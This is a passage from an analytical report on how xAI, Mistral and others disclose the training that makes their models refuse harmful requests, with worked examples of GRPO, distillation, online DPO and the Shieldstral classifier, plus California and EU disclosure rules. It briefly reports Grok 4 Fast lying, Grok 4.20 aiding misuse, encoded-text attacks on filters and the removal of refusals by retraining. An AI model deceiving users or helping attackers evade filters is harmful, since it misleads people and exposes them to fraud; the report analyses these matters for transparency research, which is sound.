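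But SpaceXAI doesn't refer readers to the Grok 4.20 card for its training methods. Grok 4.5 is also the first of a new family of models, developed with the coding company Cursor, so a reader can't assume that xAI trained it the same way as earlier models. Repeated wording would be weak evidence anyway, because xAI copied its statement about an honesty instruction into the Grok 4 Fast card, where it was apparently false.

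In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI left the sentence on safety unchanged but described the training of the model's abilities in more detail than before, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission either. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write examples of reasoning, software engineering and office work, used other models to remove faulty ones, and built environments for tasks such as web development and computer-aided design. Some of Grok 4.5's tendencies to refuse requests may have passed to Grok 4.6 through those examples, but SpaceXAI doesn't discuss this.

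New legal requirements may have influenced the format of the cards, but they wouldn't have prevented xAI from repeating two paragraphs it had already published. The later cards clearly disclose less about safety training, but it's only a plausible guess that the methods stayed the same. SpaceXAI could clarify this by stating in the next card whether the Grok 4.20 description still applies.

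## What Mistral documents and leaves out

Anyone can download the weights of Mistral's largest models, so outsiders can test them more freely than Amazon's Nova or Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. But Mistral has published very little about how it trains these models to refuse harmful requests. It has written much more about how it trains models to reason and about safeguards its customers can add.

### Mistral 7B and its optional safety prompt

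Mistral already left safeguards largely to its users in 2023, when it released Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) describes a chat version fine-tuned on public instruction datasets. It calls this version a "simple and preliminary demonstration" and doesn't mention any safety training, although the public datasets may have contained some refusals. Mistral noted on the chat version's model card that the model had no moderation mechanism.

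For products that needed restrictions, Jiang and colleagues offered a system prompt of four short sentences, including an instruction to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". With this system prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts they tried. They don't report how many it declined without the system prompt, so this result alone doesn't show how much the system prompt helped. Microsoft's tests for the Phi-3 paper provide a hint, because Mistral 7B refused only 8 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Microsoft used different prompts and possibly a different version of the model, but the gap is so large that Mistral's system prompt probably accounted for most of the refusals.

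The system prompt made the model slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to general questions out of 10, Mistral 7B scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B Chat how to kill a Linux process. Mistral 7B answered with Mistral's safety prompt in place, while Llama 2 declined with Meta's. Both models answered correctly without a system prompt, so Meta's prompt triggered the refusal. This is only one question, and the paper has no wider test of harmless requests.

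Jiang and colleagues also used Mistral 7B as a filter, prompting it to label prompts and answers as acceptable or as one of three kinds of unacceptable content: illegal activities, hateful or violent material, and unqualified advice, such as medical advice. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, its precision was 99.4% and its recall 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the filter would wrongly block 44 ordinary prompts and let through about 6 adversarial ones.

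### The documents for three recent models

| Model | Documents from Mistral | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 (December 2025) | Model card, launch post, downloadable documentation | Uses, settings and benchmark results |
| Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Model card | Price, licence and API functions |
| Large 4 (October 2026) | Posts on the preview and on the open weights, page in the product documentation | Coding, cybersecurity and running the model privately |

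Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Mistral writes in the model's Hugging Face card that it is "fine-tuned for instruction tasks", which is the closest the card comes to mentioning safety training. Mistral lists three limitations: weaker reasoning than dedicated reasoning models, weaker vision than specialised models, and the difficulty of running such a large model. It does not list harmful answers or invented facts. The licence section bans violating other people's rights in general terms but does not list prohibited uses.

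Mistral advises deployers to write a system prompt that defines "a clear environment and use case", and it advertises the model's "strong adherence" to such prompts. A deployer could therefore use the system prompt to add safety rules. But when Grok 4.20 helped more often with misuse that the system prompt encouraged, xAI blamed the model's strong adherence to system prompts.

Mistral (2025) doesn't discuss safety training in the launch post, *Introducing Mistral 3*, either. It promises "the transparency and control of open-source models" and refers customers to its AI governance site for technical documentation. Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026 and recommends Large 4 instead, but people who downloaded the weights can keep using them.

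Medium 3.5 combines abilities that Mistral had previously divided among separate chat, reasoning and coding models, according to LabIndex, a website that lists AI models. Users can also set how much it reasons, so a refusal rate measured with little reasoning might not apply at a higher setting. Grok 4 Fast, for example, lied at quite different rates with and without reasoning.

The website ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, has summarised the Medium 3.5 card. Its summary covers prices, the licence, the length of text the model can handle and the functions of the API. The only safety item is access to Mistral's moderation service, which works outside the model. ConductAtlas looks mainly for legal and commercial terms, so it could have missed a technical remark, but it counted only two sentences in the version of 23 September 2026, which leaves little room for an account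 of training.

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. The model has 1 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights as promised, after three more weeks of training had improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores. The released model therefore differs slightly from the preview, and any refusal tests from early October need repeating.

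In its post on the open weights, Mistral advertises Large 4 as "Trusted by Defenders". Microsoft restricted MAI-Cyber-1-Flash because skills that help defenders also help attackers, but anyone can download Large 4. That makes it especially important to know which hacking requests Mistral trained Large 4 to refuse and how well that training worked.

### The AI governance site

Mistral's governance site has a page for the Large 3 family, which includes the base model (the version before post-training) and the chat version. The page offers the latest documentation as a zip file. Its table of release dates lists both versions as a "General Purpose AI Model", a category in EU law that comes with documentation duties.

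Mistral describes the archive as technical documentation "for customers", and the page doesn't list its contents. Neither the Hugging Face card nor the launch post covers safety training, so the archive is the most likely place for an account of it. But most researchers probably start from the model's download page on Hugging Face, and the card there doesn't mention the archive.

Documentation for a whole model family can also leave it unclear which version a statement covers. A statement about filtering pretraining data would apply to both versions of Large 3, but a statement about refusals could apply only to the chat version, because the base model has had no post-training. Useful documentation would specify the version for each statement.

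### What third parties mark as undisclosed

NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025), a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, has "Undisclosed" in every field on the training data, including the type of data and how Mistral collected and labelled it. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* gives the type of data as text and images, but again lists the collection method as "Undisclosed".

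These are NVIDIA's labels. NVIDIA says it did not develop Large 3 and links to Mistral's card, so "Undisclosed" probably means NVIDIA received no information or found none. The fields also concern training data in general, so a company could fill in all of them without explaining how it taught a model to refuse.

The European Open Source AI Index is an academic project that rates how open AI models are. In *Mistral Large 3* (2026), it credits Mistral with releasing the weights of both versions, but it found no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data, no training code and no research paper on the model. It describes the model card as containing "primarily inference information", meaning instructions for running the model.

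The index's link to the card leads to a model from another company, MiniMax, and the index lists no information on hardware, even though Mistral states that it used 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. Despite these errors, its description of the card is accurate, because most of the card is settings and sample code.

### How Mistral trains models to reason

Mistral's research papers are far more detailed. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, explain how Mistral trained its first reasoning models, Magistral Medium and Magistral Small. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

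$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $\mu$ is the average reward in the group. The reward has four parts:

- 0.1 for the correct format (an answer in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading)
- 0.9 for a correct solution
- 0.1 for reasoning and answering in the language of the question
- a deduction of up to 0.1 for excessive length

Suppose the model writes four answers of acceptable length. Two are correct and earn 1.1 each, one is wrong but meets the other requirements and earns 0.2, and one has the wrong format and earns 0. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6.

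None of these rewards depends on safety. The training problems don't involve it either, because Rastogi and colleagues used only problems with solutions that a program can check, about 38,000 in mathematics and 35,000 in coding. It is harder for a program to check whether a model was right to refuse a request.

Rastogi and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Mistral Medium 3, because the model drifted a long way regardless and the penalty required extra computing power. This could have affected safety indirectly, because the training then had no term to preserve any refusals Mistral Medium 3 had learned.

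The model may have kept those refusals anyway. Rastogi and colleagues tested several other abilities and found that they held up well, with scores rising from 87.2 to 87.4 for using software functions and from 86.8 to 87.4 for following instructions. They didn't include refusals in that comparison, though they could easily have done so. For Magistral Small, they included 10% general instruction data in the supervised fine-tuning stage to preserve skills other than reasoning, but they don't say whether it contained any refusals.

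### Refusals that a model could inherit

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights. Mistral made them by removing parts of a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, and training the smaller models to imitate it, which is called distillation. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the small models imitated a different model, Mistral Medium 3.

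In this kind of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for it, and $p_S(v)$ is the student's.

Suppose the training data includes a request for a scam text message. The teacher starts its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.9, and the student does so with probability 0.3. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the loss is about 0.79, and it falls to 0 as the student's probability rises to 0.9. The student can therefore learn to refuse even if nobody wrote a safety example for it, but if the teacher would write the scam message, the student learns to write it too.

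Liu and colleagues found that teacher models that had already had preference training produced better student models. They measured ability, but the teachers could also pass on any refusals they learned in that training.

After SFT, Mistral used an online form of DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, but here the model writes two new answers to each prompt during training. A reward model then estimates the probability $p$ that people would prefer the first one. The loss takes both possibilities into account, and a standard way of writing such a loss is:

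$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of the first answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. If the reward model gives a 95% probability that a refusal is better than a scam message, training aims for a margin of about 2.9. At 55%, the target is about 0.2. So when the reward model rates the two answers as nearly equal, the student learns almost no preference for refusing.

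How the reward model scores answers to harmful requests is therefore crucial, but Liu and colleagues describe only the format of its training data. They report one fixed rule, under which an answer that repeats itself endlessly always loses. Mistral could have added a similar rule for answers that break a safety policy, much like Microsoft AI's gate for MAI-Thinking-1, but the paper doesn't mention one.

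Mistral trained the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 with SFT on chains of thought, then GRPO, then online DPO. Liu and colleagues list seven subjects for the chains of thought, including mathematics, general dialogue and tool use, but not safety. Microsoft, by contrast, prepared special safety examples for Phi-4-reasoning.

In part of the GRPO stage, an AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as faithfulness to the prompt, and the reward was the share of criteria met. If harmlessness were one of five criteria, a scam message that met the other four would still get a reward of 0.8, which is the problem Microsoft AI solved with its gate.

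Liu and colleagues write that online DPO improved the two larger models on "alignment benchmarks", which measure how good the models are at conversation rather than how safe they are. The paper doesn't mention any safety data, rewards or tests.

Mistral may still have done safety training. The SFT data may have contained refusals, the raters behind the reward model may have preferred them, and the teacher models may have passed them on. The paper doesn't report whether any of this happened, though it is detailed enough to explain how Mistral chose which layers to remove.

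### Safeguards for deployers to choose

Mistral's safety publications mostly describe tools that work outside the chat model. In *Mistral Moderation API*, Mistral (2024) called "system level guardrails" critical to protecting its customers' products. It released a classifier that sorted text into nine categories and that customers could adapt to their own "safety standards". The same service moderated Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, so a refusal in Le Chat did not necessarily show how Mistral had trained the model. Mistral has since replaced that classifier with one whose categories include crime and jailbreaking.

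Mistral stated its reasons most clearly in August 2026, when it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier. According to *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the right answer to a safety question "depends on the product, the audience, and the moment". Mistral's example is content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could be harmful on a mental health platform.

Shieldstral therefore has no fixed list of forbidden subjects. The deployer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this message try to obtain someone's banking password?", and Shieldstral returns a score:

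$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw values that the model assigns to the two answers. If they are 1 and −1, the score is about 0.88. The deployer decides how high a score has to be before the product blocks the message. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, deployers also have to run Shieldstral themselves because Mistral doesn't offer it through its API.

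Mistral explains how this filter was trained much better than it explains how its chat models were trained to refuse requests. It converted public safety datasets to a common format and told the model how strict to be with each one. It then created groups of policies that are easy to confuse and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that the text broke one policy but not a similar one. Finally, it merged the original chat model with a version trained on public data and another trained with the generated examples. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a small model trained this way can match or beat much larger classifiers with fixed categories.

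The published results mostly support this. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives the classifier an F1 score of 99.4 out of 100 for recognising the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark. The card also includes some poor results, such as a score of 70.3 on a multilingual set of toxic prompts, where an NVIDIA classifier scored 86.1. Unlike the Large 3 card, this one has a section on safety limitations, in which Mistral warns that encoded text can make the classifier less reliable. Microsoft's red team used encoded requests against Phi-3, so deployers should expect this kind of attack.

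### Is it enough to let deployers decide?

Mistral is right that no single refusal policy suits every product. A bank's fraud team may need realistic scam messages for staff training, while a chatbot for pensioners should never write them. Trained refusals also offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because someone with the necessary skill can remove them with further training.

But a deployer choosing safeguards needs to know how the model behaves without them, because a filter that is adequate for one model could be inadequate for another. Suppose a filter catches 90% of scam messages. If a model writes a scam message in response to 600 of 1,000 requests, 60 get past the filter. If the model refuses more often and writes only 50, 5 get through.

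The argument also holds only if the deployer wants safeguards. A fraudster who downloads Large 4 is a deployer too, and will choose none. If the model were trained to refuse, the fraudster would at least have to find a jailbreak or retrain it, which some wouldn't manage. A separate filter like Shieldstral is no obstacle, because the fraudster doesn't have to install it.

A developer also can't leave the choice entirely to others, because people who download a chat model get whatever tendencies its training produced, whether Mistral planned them or not. Mistral could let deployers set their own rules and still publish the model's refusal rates, the subjects covered in its safety training and the amount of data used. Its position is a reason to offer adjustable filters, but it doesn't justify leaving out this information.

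### What open weights reveal

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps themselves, as Microsoft did when it tested Mistral 7B and Mistral-Nemo. With the weights of Large 3 or Large 4, researchers can repeat the same test as often as they like, with or without a system prompt or filter. They could even use Shieldstral to count the refusals, since Mistral designed it to recognise them. (It scored 94.6 on this task with answers to XSTest prompts.)

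Mistral also released the base version of Large 3, so anyone can compare the model before and after post-training. As with the Nova checkpoints, the comparison would reflect all of post-training, not just safety training, and a base model may simply be bad at following instructions.

Distillation makes it harder to compare Ministral 3's base and chat versions. Liu and colleagues found that imitating a post-trained teacher worked better even during pretraining. If Mistral built the released base models this way, they may already have learned to refuse some requests, and the comparison would then underestimate how much of the chat versions' caution came from post-training, whether the teacher's or their own.

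Deployers who have the weights can correct problems they find by adding Shieldstral, writing a stricter system prompt, or fine-tuning the model on their own examples of refusals, and can then measure whether the change worked. Customers who use a closed model through an API usually have fewer options and can't be sure that the developer hasn't changed the model between tests.

None of this shows how Mistral produced the behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds that Large 4 refuses 95% of requests for scam messages. Mistral may have trained it on thousands of refusals written by specialists or copied the behaviour from an older model through distillation, or the model may have learned it from chatbot conversations on the internet. Any of these could lead to the same refusal rate, and the weights don't include a record of the training examples, the raters' instructions or the rewards.

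The difference would matter to a deployer fine-tuning the model on its own documents. Refusals that Mistral reinforced with many varied examples might survive this better than refusals the model picked up by chance. A deployer who doesn't know which kind the model has can only fine-tune it and test it again, and must repeat this for every new version.

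## What laws and transparency rankings ask developers to reveal

California and the European Union both require AI developers to publish information about new models. But neither makes them tell the public how they trained a model to refuse harmful requests, so xAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft have mostly decided for themselves what to publish about this. EU regulators can demand much more, but the public doesn't see what they receive. Researchers at Stanford and other universities rank AI companies by how much they disclose, but only a handful of the ranking's 100 questions cover safety training.

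### What California requires with a new model

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The law covers "frontier models", which are models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

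Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lists what a developer must publish no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model:

| Developer | Required information |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety framework |

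None of these items concerns training methods or the requests a model should refuse. "Catastrophic risk" is also a narrow term, covering events such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer wouldn't have to disclose that its model writes scam text messages for anyone who asks.

The safety framework comes closest to covering safety training. Large developers must publish one that describes how they approach "applying mitigations" for catastrophic risks. Refusal training is one such mitigation, but a sentence saying that the company uses refusal training and input filters would probably satisfy this requirement. In an analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer,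 under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025).

xAI appears to have followed California's list when it wrote the Grok 4.20 card, three months after the law took effect. The card has entries on languages, output types, intended uses and contact details, all of which are on the list. This is only an inference from the match. The card's description of how xAI taught Grok to reason about its refusal policy has no counterpart in the list, so xAI could drop it from the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards without breaking this part of the law.

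The Grok 4.5 card is dated six days after the launch, but the law requires the information by deployment. This doesn't prove a violation, because a developer can publish the required items anywhere on its website and xAI may have done so earlier.

Mistral Large 4 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 probably fall outside the law altogether. A common rule of thumb for the computing operations in training is:

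$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, so Mistral would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach $10^{26}$ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion, so it would have needed about 480 trillion. Developers that publish their token counts usually report tens of trillions at most. Reinforcement learning also adds operations, but it would have to add a great many to bring either model to $10^{26}$ if it was trained on that many tokens.

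Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power was used to train most models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that only IBM and Writer disclosed this figure. It is therefore often hard to tell whether a developer had to publish a report.

### What the EU keeps for regulators

The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes large language models. Its rules for them took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Act and the Code together create several documents for different readers:

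| Document | Who receives it | What it covers about training |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The public | Types and sources of data |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Those companies | The data, but not the training methods |
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request | Training methods and the reasons for the main design choices |
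| Safety and security report | The AI Office | How the developer trained the model and which topics it should refuse |

The last document applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and Large 4 would reach it with about 34 trillion training tokens. The technical documentation for models with systemic risk must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. EU law therefore covers safety training, but only in documents that developers don't have to publish in full.

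The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), also contrasts the reports California requires developers to publish with similar information the EU requires them to give regulators. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation "in whole or in part", but doesn't require it. Mistral's governance site, which has technical documentation for customers, is consistent with these rules.

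Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Under the safety and security chapter, developers report their training methods and refusal topics to the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore know how xAI trained Grok 4.5 to refuse, even though xAI published only one sentence about it.

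### The public summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) shows how little the public EU document reveals about safety training. It is a five-page form with boxes to tick. xAI reports that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. In each case it ticked the highest box available, so the real figures could be slightly or vastly higher.

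xAI also discloses that it collected data up to June 2026, used its own web crawler, licensed some text and images, and trained on users' conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings. On safety, it writes that it "curated and filtered" the data "for quality and safety". It adds that it screened out potentially illegal content with keyword rules and classifiers. The form doesn't show how many examples taught Grok to refuse, who wrote them, or what they covered.

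The updated version for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is more informative. SpaceXAI confirms that it made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, partly on anonymised records of how people work in the coding tool Cursor. It used AI models, including Grok 4.3, to generate training data. It also says that some models "may be used" to generate examples for several purposes, including safety.

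That last remark partly answers the question of who or what wrote the safety examples. But "may be used" doesn't confirm that SpaceXAI did this for Grok 4.6, and the summary includes no amounts.

Some summaries also give incomplete accounts of training data. *Ministral 3 3B*, an outside review by the AI Accountability Lab, gives Mistral's summary for that model 57.93% for transparency, a grade of C, and notes that it lacks a list of the websites Mistral crawled.

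### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more information than either law requires developers to reveal. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the December 2025 edition, the third since 2023. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then gave the companies a chance to respond.

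Three of the four developers appear in the 2025 ranking:

| Company | Model | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | The researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Not scored | 14 | The researchers |
| Microsoft | None | Scored | Not scored | None |

The average was 41, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for last place. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined to take part in 2025. Wan and colleagues list the reasons companies gave for declining, but don't identify the companies. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, one said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and one said its staff were too busy. The second reason is weak because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

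Stanford University (2025) described Mistral's 37-point fall as a significant decrease in transparency, but noted that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Mistral had also written its own report in 2024, which let it reveal information it hadn't published elsewhere. In 2025 it left the report to the researchers, who could use only the information they found.

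Many companies made the same choice. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Mistral's lower score therefore reflects a harder test and less cooperation, and possibly less openness, but the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

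Mistral scored 0 out of 34 in the part of the index about how companies built their models. The researchers probably didn't miss much about its training. They also searched with an AI agent, which found material that people had overlooked for 12 indicators about the use of Mistral's model. But on how companies built their models, the agent found extra material for at most one indicator per company.

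### The few points for safety training

Five indicators concern "model mitigations". One of them is about preventing theft of the weights, which leaves four that bear directly on safety training. Wan and colleagues publish each company's total for the group and name the companies that met most of the indicators. Together, these figures give the following results:

| What the company had to disclose | Amazon | Mistral | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
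|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The safety measures used in post-training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test results before and after the measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Mistral earned its only point in this group for security, which is unrelated to training a model to refuse. None of the 13 companies released enough material for outsiders to repeat its before-and-after tests.

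A few relevant indicators elsewhere cover the stages of training, the instructions given to people who write training data, the behaviours a model should avoid, and the system prompt. Even with these included, safety training accounts for roughly a tenth of the total. A company could describe its refusal training in full and still score badly because it said nothing about water use, licensing deals or its number of users.

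Amazon got the point for naming its post-training measures, although it doesn't name a training method in its technical report on Nova Premier. The researchers worked from a separate report that Amazon prepared for the index, so someone who reads only the technical report may learn less than the score suggests. Voluntary questionnaires can also produce very little information, as Amazon's OECD report showed.

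### Checking xAI's score against its model cards

xAI's score of 14 applies to Grok 3, which had no model card. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* explains each point, and two of the decisions are hard to reconcile. In its draft Risk Management Framework, xAI listed safeguards that it "may potentially utilize", including refusal training and filters. The researchers gave no point for post-training measures, because the draft applied only to future models. But they accepted the same list as evidence that xAI protected its current products against attacks.

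The first decision is better because a list of measures that xAI might use someday doesn't show how it trained or protected Grok 3.

xAI also got a point for publishing its system prompts. To earn it, a company has to disclose the full text for at least one product. In July 2025, however, xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to lines that it had left out of the published prompts. The point may still be correct if the prompt for another product was complete, but the score gives no hint of the problem.

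The Grok 4.20 card would do better on the four safety training indicators. An estimate based on the published criteria looks like this:

| Indicator | Grok 3, official score | Grok 4.20 card, estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety measures used in post-training | 0 | 1 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 0 | 1 |
| Test results before and after | 0 | 0 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 0 | 0 |

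The card, xAI's fullest account of its refusal training, would add only about two points on these indicators. It describes refusal training against misuse and a separate penalty for lying and sabotage, which should earn the first two points if the scorers accept the list as complete. It wouldn't earn the third because it has no results for a version of the model without the safety training.

The much shorter Grok 4.6 card might get the first point too. Stanford CRFM's sample of a satisfactory answer is only two sentences long. In it, an imaginary developer says that it uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to address risks, and no other methods. The index can therefore show that a company has disclosed the basic facts, but not whether it did so in a sentence or a detailed paper.

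The ranking also leaves out papers about other models because the researchers scored only one model per company. Mistral therefore got no credit for explaining its reinforcement learning in the *Magistral* paper. Microsoft declined to take part, so the ranking omits its account of the break-fix cycle for Phi-3, even though Microsoft published before-and-after results, which few companies do.

### Why developers withhold details

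Mistral gives a commercial reason for not disclosing how it trains its models. In a help page quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, the company writes that it doesn't "communicate on our training datasets" and keeps "the training logic for models" proprietary. California's law allows for this kind of reason by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the law doesn't require an account of safety training, so developers can leave one out without giving a reason.

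Wan and colleagues reply that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM scored 95 and met every indicator on how it built its model, including those on cost and data sources, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. This shows that a business can survive such openness, but IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so the recipe would help a competitor much less than a leading model's would. MAI-Thinking-1 is a stronger example, because Microsoft AI explained in detail how it rewarded refusals in a model with a trillion weights.

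The commercial argument for secrecy is partly right. xAI trained Grok 4.20 with methods similar to those OpenAI had published in two papers, so OpenAI's openness helped a competitor. But those methods helped xAI make its model refuse harmful requests, which benefits the public and probably does little harm to OpenAI's business. A company has a better case for keeping secret how it made its model good at coding.

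Wan and colleagues argue that copyright cases, such as the one Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. They also suggest that publishing a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model harms. Copyright claims mostly concern books, articles and images used in pretraining, and hardly apply to refusals that a developer's own staff wrote. Liability is more relevant to safety training, because a company that reports a high rate of harmful answers gives future plaintiffs useful evidence.

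Developers also argue that details could help attackers. In the draft framework that Stanford CRFM quotes, xAI reserved the right to redact information to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and said it might show the full version to outside testers or government agencies. Wan and colleagues accept that openness about security involves difficult trade-offs, but think companies can describe how they protect their weights with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google did so, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

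The same distinction applies to safety training. A list of the jailbreaks a developer used in training would show an attacker which ones to avoid, and a filter's exact threshold could help someone evade it. It is much harder to see how a fraudster could use the number of refusal examples or the fact that a developer used DPO. xAI already publishes Grok's refusal policy and many of its system prompts, which attackers can study. The share of harmful requests that Grok answered before its safety training would help them far less, because the public can't use that version.
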